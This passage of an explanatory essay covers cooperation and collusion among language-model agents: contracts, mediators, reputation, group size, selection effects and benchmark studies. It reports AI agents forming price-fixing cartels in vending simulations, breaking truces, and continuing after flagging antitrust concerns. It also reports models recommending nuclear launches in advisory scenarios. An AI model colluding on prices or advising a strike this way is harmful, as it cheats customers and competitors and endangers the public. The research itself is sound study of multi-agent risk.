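The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

A good mediator for the flooding game holds back for both assistants if both delegate and, if only one delegates, floods on its behalf. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If B stays out, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator floods for A, and flooding is A's best reply.

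A contract might require any assistant that floods to pay the other 2 points, which would make holding back the dominant action. An assistant that holds back would get 2 points whatever the other does, because it is compensated if the other floods. An assistant that floods would get only 1 point, either because it pays the other 2 of its 3 points or because both flood and the payments cancel.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

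| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

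Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often, about half the time in most games. With a mechanism, the models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, so the higher scores don't depend on the agents caring about each other.

The δ condition was a poor guide to how well repetition worked. The threshold is 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the second player in the trust game. All are below the δ of 0.8, so cooperation was an equilibrium in every game. But the trust game had the highest threshold and the best score, while the traveler's dilemma had the lowest threshold and one of the worst scores. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against.

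Tewolde and colleagues also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition worked about equally well. Both values are above the threshold of 0.5, so these runs don't test the condition. A run at 0.3 would show whether the agents stop cooperating when cooperation is no longer in their interest.

Contracts had the highest average, partly because they require little skill from the weaker models. Once a good contract is in force, an agent only has to notice that cooperating now has a higher payoff. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made full cooperation weakly dominant, meaning it was never worse than the alternative. GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate reliably, even to a mediator that would have benefited them.

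A contract can raise the group's total without dividing it fairly. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. An agent can therefore lose by agreeing to bad terms, although these averages varied a lot between the three repetitions. The software also enforced every contract and mediator perfectly, whereas outside a simulation someone has to collect the payments.

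### Why reputation did badly

In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation as well as repeated play with the same partner can, because an agent that defects will later meet partners who know about it and defect in return. But this requires agents to judge why someone defected. An agent with a defection on its record may have exploited a cooperative partner or punished one that had defected. If agents treat both cases alike, they will punish the punishers, which gives each agent a reason to leave punishment to others, as it had when punishing cost tokens.

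The extended version supplied some of the missing information, but scores fell further. The strategy in Tewolde and colleagues' proof labels every agent good or bad and updates the labels from a complete history, but the agents in the experiment saw only three rounds. A weaker version of the theoretical result still holds with a limited history, so the short memory made cooperation harder but not impossible.

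In the first round, when no agent had a record, most models free rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveler's dilemma 50–100% of the time. This gave many agents a bad record from the start, and models defected against partners that had just defected in 80–100% of cases. Surprisingly, the models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

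Doubts about the other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' explanations under reputation. Cooperation tended to weaken with more history and a higher chance of future rounds, though both should have strengthened it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, agents with the simpler records averaged 4.96 out of 5 points, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. Records seem to work when agents only need reassurance, but much less well when agents can gain by exploiting a partner. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing systems with an explicit rule about which actions count as bad, so that agents don't each have to invent one.

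### After the weaker models lose users

Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. All six models started with equal shares, and the shares of the more successful ones grew over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average with equal shares | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
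| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

There are no figures for reputation, because the method needs a separate score for each match-up, and under reputation each agent's partners kept changing.

Without a mechanism, switching removed what little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o lost users by cooperating with agents that exploited it. With a mechanism, the models that lost users were mostly those that handled it badly, again including GPT-4o. The near-perfect score for repetition is the most encouraging of these results, because repetition needs no outside enforcer. But the calculation only changed how common the existing models were, and didn't include new models trained to exploit the cooperative ones.

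### Extortion and feuds

Repetition can also sustain an unfair arrangement. Suppose assistant A holds back five times out of seven after B has held back, and always floods after B has flooded. Each time B holds back, it loses 1 point now but raises the chance that A holds back next round by 5/7. A's holding back is worth 2 points to B, so if the chance of another round is 80%, B's expected gain is 0.8 × 5/7 × 2, or about 1.14 points. This is more than the 1 point it loses, so B does best to hold back every time. A then averages 2.29 points a round and B only 1.43.

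William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such extortionate strategies in 2012. B can resist by flooding until A offers better terms, but B loses 0.43 points a round while doing so, and resistance works only if A can change its strategy. If both assistants use the extortionate strategy, they eventually both flood permanently.

A feud starts when a threat fails to deter and the agents carry it out. Some feuds are easy to end. Suppose two tit-for-tat assistants are retaliating in turn after a mistake. With a δ of 0.8, the one due to retaliate would get a total of 8.3 points by retaliating and 10 by not doing so. It only has to realise that its partner is copying it. Under grim trigger, neither can end the feud alone, because holding back while the other floods earns nothing. They could agree to start afresh, but agents that expect a fresh start after every defection have less reason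 to avoid defecting.

### Cartels

The condition that sustains cooperation can also sustain a cartel. The two sellers in the earlier price war each earned $15 at a price of $4. Either could earn $25 once by undercutting the other, but the price would then fall to $2 and each would earn $5. Keeping the price at $4 therefore requires δ ≥ (25 − 15)/(25 − 5), which is again 1/2. Sellers who change prices daily and expect to be in business next month have a δ far above 1/2.

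Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high this way without agreeing to. A study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) made it a concern for AI. They used pricing programs based on Q-learning, a simple method for learning the long-run value of each action by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price in a repeated market, even though they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

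Later work found that the result depends on market conditions and the learning method. According to *Institutional AI*, the stability of such prices varies with timing and with what the sellers can observe. *How language model agents reshape price competition* ran seven other learning methods, including one called UCB, against one another in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after 10 million rounds, but two copies of UCB stayed near the highest price allowed. Trial-and-error learning therefore leads to collusion with some methods but not in general.

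Language models can write to each other, and they can start colluding much sooner because they can reason about how a rival will respond instead of learning it over many rounds.

### Vending machines that fix prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at one location and can email each other. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

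A later test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same street. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes one agreement from it. The agents paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus matched the new price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus, but management never intervened in anything.

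The formula shows why this agreement was so weak. Suppose two sellers split the customers evenly. If the rival punishes undercutting only by matching the lower price, the cheater takes all the sales for a day and afterwards earns 64 cents a bottle instead of 65. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 0.98. The threshold falls to about 1/2 only if the rival threatens to cut its price almost to cost.

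Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

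Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, its rivals in four Arena games, did not collude either. The basic setup was the same as before, so the opportunity to form a cartel doesn't explain the change. Opus 5.5 had different opponents, which may have mattered, but it refused so consistently that its training is probably the reason.

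Newer models are not always more restrained, though. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents in the Arena, and a larger share of those emails were about coordination.

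These cartels are explicit. The agents proposed prices in writing, which leaves evidence that an owner or a regulator can read, whereas tacit collusion leaves no evidence except the prices themselves.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is about tacit collusion. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as much more frequent adjustments.

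Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both adopted it, margins rose by 28%, according to an early version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations forecast demand or control costs, because stations with no competitor should then have gained too. It is consistent with software gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. But Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, and could not inspect the programs. The study shows that automated pricing can weaken competition in a real market, but the software predates language-model agents, so the results don't show how often today's agents would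 do the same.

### A price war or a cartel

The same repeated market can produce either a price war or stable high prices, because both patterns can sustain themselves. If sellers expect to be undercut, keeping prices high loses them customers, but if they expect any cut to start a price war, keeping prices high is safer. In *Agent Bazaar*, whether a price war broke out depended on the model running the firms.

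The outcome can also depend on how the owner sets up an agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, some agents set a new price every round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. When two of these agents competed, they kept prices well above the competitive level, even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Other agents read a summary and set a pricing plan for 25 rounds at a time. When two of these competed, their prices fell towards the competitive level.

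The explanation given there is that a full price history makes it easy to recognise and maintain a shared high price, whereas an agent working from summaries treats a failed attempt at a high price as a reason to lower its price. The two setups differ in several ways, so it isn't certain which difference matters most. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still earned more than they would have under full competition.

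Cartels are also harder to sustain when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that unequal patience undermines high prices, because the less patient agent gains more from undercutting. A larger share of the profit can sometimes keep that agent in the cartel. Suppose a seller that undercuts captures the whole market once, and a price war then eliminates all profit. A seller with discount factor δ needs a share of at least 1 − δ to stay in the cartel. If one seller's δ is 0.3, it would need 70% of the profit, and the remaining 30% would be enough for the other only if its δ were at least 0.7.

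Price wars can happen even within a cartel. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that colluding sellers who can't see each other's prices may have to start a price war whenever their sales drop unexpectedly. Weak demand might explain the drop, but if sellers always accepted that explanation, secret price cuts would go unpunished. A regulator therefore can't conclude from occasional price collapses that the sellers are competing.

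The two outcomes harm different people. In the example with two sellers and ten buyers, raising the price from $2 to $4 transfers $20 from the buyers to the sellers. In the smoother market from the same section, raising the price from $4 to $5.50 also cuts total sales from 12 units to 9, so some buyers go without, and no one gains what those buyers lose. A price war harms the sellers first, and it harms buyers only if a surviving seller is then free to raise its price.

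Contracts and mediators gave good results, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also support collusion. A contract that stops assistants from flooding a service would work just as well to stop sellers from cutting prices. A platform that enforces agreements between agents therefore has to decide which ones to enforce. A limit on requests also helps the service's other users, while a minimum price makes customers pay more under an agreement they had no say in.

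## The number of agents and selection for the most profitable ones

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators on two or three agents at a time, but hundreds of assistants may share one online service. In a larger group, an agent often gains less from its own contribution, and the others find it harder to tell who has stopped contributing. Users may also copy whichever agents earn the most, which spreads defection if those agents are defectors.

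### What a contributor gets back

Suppose n agents each have one token and share a common pot like the earlier one, but with a multiplier of k. A contributor then gets back k/n of its token. These are the figures for k = 2.

| Agents | Return on own token | Net cost of contributing | Contributors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 32 |

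If everyone contributes, each agent gets 2 whatever the group's size, compared with 1 if nobody contributes. But a lone contributor among 64 agents loses almost its whole token.

### Singling out a defector

If the agents play repeatedly and all stop contributing for good after any defection, the earlier formula for δ gives a threshold of 0.33 for four agents and 0.49 for 64. The threshold stays below 0.5 however many agents there are. Without mistakes, a large group therefore needs only a little more patience than a small one to keep contributing.

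Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain in larger groups. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, at least one agent fails in about 4% of rounds in a group of four and 47% in a group of 64. If any missed contribution ends cooperation, it lasts about 25 rounds on average in the smaller group and two in the larger one. The larger group could overlook a few missed contributions, but then an agent could hold back on purpose and pass it off as an accident.

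*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* points out that in groups of three or more, withholding contributions to punish a free rider also hurts the members who contribute. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that when players make independent mistakes, collective punishment works only if the expected number of rounds grows exponentially with group size.

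Large groups can cooperate with much less patience if they can check individual members and punish only the offenders. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel, does this with more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their sales and can impound syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize a farm.

### Olson's argument and its exceptions

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" (quoted in Esteban and Ray, 2001, *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*). A member of a large group bears the full burden of its contribution but receives only a small fraction of the benefit. Olson made an exception for "privileged" groups, in which one member gains enough from the collective good to provide some of it alone.

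Larger groups can be more successful because they are more likely to include such a member. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) gives the example of connecting a computer centre to an international network for a fee that doesn't depend on the number of users. If one user in 100 is willing and able to pay the whole fee, a centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of getting connected. The chance is 63% with 100 users and almost 100% with 1,000. Oliver and Marwell conclude that Olson's argument holds only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it.

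The argument may also not apply to a good that requires a minimum number of contributors. Suppose each agent in a group of 64 gains 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each contributor gives up 1. If exactly 31 of the other 63 agents contribute, an agent gains 2 by giving up 1. Having half the group contribute is therefore an equilibrium at any group size.

The difficulty is deciding which half of the group should contribute. An agent should contribute only if doing so has at least a 50% chance of changing the outcome. If each of the others decides by tossing a coin, that chance is 38% in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64.

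Language models may be worse than people at dividing up roles in this way. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players repeatedly adjusted their guesses using feedback about the group as a whole. Performance fell as groups grew, often more sharply for the models. Some people kept the same guess for an entire game, especially in larger groups, but no language-model agent did. Keeping the same guess left fewer players to coordinate.

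Esteban and Ray identify another exception, for groups competing for a prize. If effort gets harder quickly enough as each member does more, the larger group is more likely to win, even if its members have to divide the prize. This probably matters less for AI agents than for people, since an extra hour of computing usually costs about as much as the previous one.

Experiments with people also show that the effect of group size varies. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) kept each member's return per unit contributed (k/n) at 0.5, so each contribution was worth more in total in a larger group. Groups of 40 contributed more than groups of four. In a second game, where the total benefit of each contribution was fixed, groups of 11 cooperated less than pairs. An analysis of experiments in 18 countries, cited in *Smaller Saami Herding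 Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment*, found no significant effect of group size.

### Strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues studied how group size affects language-model strategies. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The prompt asked for a "collective" or "selfish" strategy, or used a similar word such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in total. The programs could play without further calls to the models, so the groups could have hundreds of members.

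Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the programs could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. The first two games were the public goods game described above, with k = 2, and the collective-risk game, in which at least half the group must contribute. In the third game, agents harvested a shared resource, each taking either an equal share of the stock or half of that share. If all took half their share, the stock grew back completely, but if all took their full share from a full stock, nothing was left.

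Willis and colleagues first mixed collective and selfish programs written by the same model. In the public goods game, welfare fell sharply for Claude's and GPT's programs when the collective share dropped to around 40%. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated often enough to do well without any collective ones. But its collective programs were less reliable, and all-collective groups of 64 achieved only half the possible welfare with the shared resource.

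### How users copied one another

The next simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. Their agents played in random groups of either four or 64, four games per generation. Each user then compared results with one random peer and copied the peer's model and instruction with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(π_peer − π_own))).

The payoffs π run from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly they influence copying. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. The probability rises to at most 73% for a more successful peer and falls to no less than 27% for a less successful one. A user who copies a peer receives a new program from the same set as the peer's, since users may know which assistant a peer uses without knowing its exact strategy. Users also occasionally change model or instruction at random.

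The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in each of 100 runs. Welfare is scaled so that the worst possible total is 0% and the best is 100%.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

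In the public goods game, agents in groups of four earned an average of about 1.65 per round. Those in groups of 64 earned an average of 1.04, barely more than they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

The large groups' score of 23% for collective risk is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if no agent ever contributed. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the worst total occurs when the group falls one contributor short and many agents' contributions are wasted.

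### Why small groups protect cooperation

This example uses the public goods game with k = 2 and 20 rounds. Collective agents contribute in the first round and continue as long as everyone else does. Selfish agents never contribute. Half of all agents are collective, and the groups are random.

In a group of four, a collective agent has a 1 in 8 chance of getting three collective partners, and then it earns 40. Otherwise cooperation ends after the first round, and the agent earns about 20. It earns 22.6 on average, compared with 20.8 for a selfish agent, so users who copy whichever instruction earns more will tend to choose the collective one.

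An agent in a group of 64 has about a one in nine quintillion chance that all 63 of its partners are collective. Collective agents earn 20 on average and selfish agents earn 21, so copying the more profitable agents favours selfishness. Collective agents earn more only if they make up at least 30% of the population when groups have four members, and more than 95% when groups have 64.

Willis and colleagues give a similar explanation, that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents. They raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which evens out luck in the grouping, and the results hardly changed. This fits the example, in which collective agents have a higher average payoff and don't need lucky groupings.

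The example leaves out a cleverer selfish strategy, which is to contribute for 19 rounds and defect in the last. An agent that does this earns 40.5, while its three collective partners earn 39.5 each. The selfish programs in the experiment almost always defected in the final round, though many had also defected earlier.

Self-interest partly protects the shared resource in small groups. If one agent takes its full share every round while the others take half of theirs, its harvest over 20 rounds rises by 97% in a group of 64 but only 15% in a group of four, because in the smaller group it suffers more of the damage to the stock. When Willis and colleagues made imitation four times as strong, only 12% of users in groups of four kept a collective instruction, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which managed the resource well in small groups.

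Dividing a large population of agents into small groups may help them cooperate. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that cooperation becomes impossible among many anonymous players if some never cooperate. Smaller communities can avoid this, but their members give up some opportunities to trade.

### How far the result extends

Large groups did worse than small ones in all three games at each strength of imitation (β), though the strength affected how badly they did. With β at 0.25, welfare in the public goods game was 71% in groups of four and 19% in groups of 64. With β at 4, it was 49% and 1%.

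The comparison changes both group size and a contributor's return, because k stayed at 2 as the groups grew. Keeping the return at 0.5 among 64 agents would require a k of 32. In the numerical example, this would lower the required share of collective agents only from 95% to 89%, since one selfish member would still end cooperation. More tolerant strategies would keep a large group cooperating for longer, but they would also let selfish agents profit for longer. Willis and colleagues did not run a version with a fixed return.

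Which version is more realistic depends on the good. An assistant that holds back a request frees the same amount of capacity however many others share the service, so k stays roughly fixed. A security fix for shared software helps every user, so its total value grows with the number of users.

The agents in the simulation could only cooperate or defect, and they couldn't communicate. They were also anonymous, so they couldn't punish specific defectors. Assistants calling a real service may be anonymous to one another, but the provider usually knows which account sent each request and can limit that account alone. The simulation is therefore better evidence about services without per-account limits than about online services in general.

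The users were also simplified. They could see how well their peers were doing and had no switching costs or brand loyalty. Real users may copy one another more slowly, or copy whatever is most popular instead of what works best.

### Comparing yourself with your own group

The number of agents sharing a good is different from the number a user compares itself with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept groups at six players and varied the total population. Each player started with 40 units, and each group's target was 120 units over ten rounds.

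Suppose a group that misses its target has a 90% chance of losing its savings, and five players contribute 2 units in every round. The sixth does the same but skips the last round, so the pool ends at 118 and the group misses its target. The sixth player can then expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each, although each would have kept 20 if the group had reached the target. If the six compare results only among themselves, the player who caused the group to fail looks the most successful.

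In a population of six agents, selection gave the most weight to Qwen3-235B, which often skipped the last round. When the risk was 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. With 30 agents in overlapping groups, users could see that agents in successful groups earned far more. Selection then instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, at risks of 50% and 90%. This reversal did not hold when payoffs only weakly influenced copying.

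Small groups are therefore better for cooperation when their members are compared with many agents outside the group, not only with each other. A company that ranks its agents only against their teammates could end up rewarding the ones that hurt the team.

### From free riding to a race to the bottom

At first, an assistant that floods in the flooding game free rides on a partner that holds back. If the partner's user then copies the instruction given to the flooder, both assistants flood and neither has a cooperative partner to free ride on.

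This becomes a race to the bottom in the instructions users give. In the example with groups of four, collective agents earn more than selfish ones when they make up at least 30% of the population. Each user who switches to a selfish instruction reduces that advantage, and below 30% the remaining collective users do better by switching too. This makes the instructions strategic complements, although contributions in a single round are not.

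Once everyone has switched, users who compare results find nobody doing better, so copying gives them no reason to switch back.

Developers can gain from this process. In groups of 64, GPT's selfish programs ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. But when most of a group used them in the public goods game, welfare was close to the lowest possible. A model can therefore win most of a market by doing well against other models, and then serve its users badly once most people use it.

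Selection can lower quality even when agents don't know they are competing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of output cost one unit. Agents with altered copies of the most profitable prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent knew the payment rules or received feedback.

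Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to shorter answers were cheaper to run but left less room to work through the problem. In a second market, with no charge for tokens and a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94%. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so rewriting the prompts doesn't explain the fall. In the last round of the first market, the average answer still used 160 tokens and lost money, so there was still pressure to shorten answers.

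Selection can also favour cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a donation game over ten generations, with the top half surviving and advising the agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but fell among GPT-4o agents. The agents interacted in pairs, so they could direct generosity or punishment at a particular partner. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts and mediators also made cooperation profitable enough for selection to spread it.

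## How well strategic structure predicts which failure occurs

A deployment's strategic structure consists of its payoffs, information, repetition and number of agents. Someone can use this structure to predict a failure only if they can identify the payoffs, the agents respond to those payoffs, the game has one likely outcome, and results from simulations carry over to real deployments. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 41%.

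### Identifying the payoffs

It can be hard to tell which game a deployment resembles. To build GT-HarmBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios, Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving strategic choices by several parties, and matched each one with every game, out of six, that might describe it. On average, it matched each risk with three games.

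That number is probably too high, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to be generous. GPT-5.1 then wrote a detailed scenario with payoffs for every match, and 1,535 of these scenarios passed a quality filter. Two people read 30 of them without the payoffs and agreed on the game in 26 cases. So a detailed scenario usually has enough information to identify the game, unlike most short descriptions of a risk.

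In one scenario, two payment companies discover that someone has altered their shared ledger. Each can report the breach or keep quiet. A company that reports alone takes the blame, and one that keeps quiet while the other reports gains the other's customers. If reporting alone is the worst result for a company, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a joint cover-up is even worse, it is chicken. Which game it is depends on how likely auditors are to discover a cover-up, which neither company knows.

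The payoffs also cover only the two players, even though many of the stories describe harm to patients, voters or civilians. A model that cooperates in such a story may be protecting those people, so its choice doesn't show that it misunderstood the game.

### Responding to the payoffs

In GT-HarmBench, each model advised both sides of every scenario without seeing its other answer. The scores below show how often the two answers together produced the highest total payoff. For the last column, 14 of the 15 models saw the payoffs without the story.

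| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest model | Highest model | Average with bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% | 3% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% | 79% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% | 48% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% | 23% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% | 97% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% |

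In the coordination game, the players only need to make the same choice. In the battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option. In the no-conflict game, one action is best for everybody.

Strategic structure partly predicts which failure occurs. Models did best when nobody's interests conflicted, and they cooperated more in chicken, where mutual defection is disastrous, than in the prisoner's dilemma. But mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, occurred in 32% of the stories based on that game. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, a wider gap than that between the average scores of any two games.

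The choice of game explains much more of the variation in the models' scores when they see only payoffs than when they read stories. Across the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, it accounts for about 17% of the variation with stories and about 69% with bare payoffs. The choice of model accounts for about 48% with stories and about 15% with bare payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98% with stories to zero with bare payoffs, where 12 of the 14 models scored about zero.

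So the models can work out which action has the highest payoff, and they choose it when the prompt contains little besides the payoffs. This may partly be because a bare payoff matrix looks like a textbook exercise with a known answer. Real deployments are more like the stories, since an agent reads emails, instructions and web pages and seldom sees a table of payoffs.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models and also found large differences between games when the prompts gave rules and payoffs. Play was close to the best group outcome 64% of the time in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes and no player gains by exploiting the others' effort. The figure was 2.4% in a public goods game and 0.5% in a shared-resource game, both of which let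 a player gain that way.

### Changes that should make no difference

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its strategic structure unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of scaling in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with penalties ranging from a hundredth of their original size to 1,000 times that size. All five models changed how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45%, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%. The biggest changes came when the penalties were fractions.

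Qwen3 and Grok also cooperated more at every scale when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. The story was about suspects under interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean willing to confess. Han and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The forms and menus through which agents choose also affect their behaviour. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), seven models chose how much to take from a shared resource or give to a shared good, with a suggested number already filled in. In the resource game, models on average moved towards every suggested number, including 26 tokens, which is best for neither the individual nor the group. The same model could follow a suggestion closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another.

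Other wording changes also affected cooperation. Moral language in the instructions raised it in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), presenting a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raised cooperation by 31 percentage points, but this estimate relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

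### Changing only the language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) kept the strategic problem fixed and changed the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention morality or casualties. Each model answered each scenario 30 times in each language (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese).

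The table gives the launch rates for four of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are tied | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

When Alpha was already winning, it didn't need to launch, so the payoffs didn't strongly favor either choice. But when the sides were tied, the heaviest conventional attack guaranteed only a draw, and Sonnet still launched far less often in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language, so language seems to matter mainly for models that are already less likely to launch.

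Touchent then tested the effects of prompt language and reasoning language separately, using Sonnet and the scenario in which Alpha is winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language had the larger effect. However, explicitly instructing Sonnet to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so instructions about how to think can matter as much as the language.

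Sonnet's explanations suggest that Japanese led it to consider morality. Even in English, when Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The model wrote the explanation and the decision together, so this doesn't show that the moral terms caused the restraint.

Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed. The result for an English prompt with Japanese reasoning mostly avoids that problem. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it measured a model's willingness to strike, not whether two agents would provoke each other into striking.

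### Why the interventions had different effects

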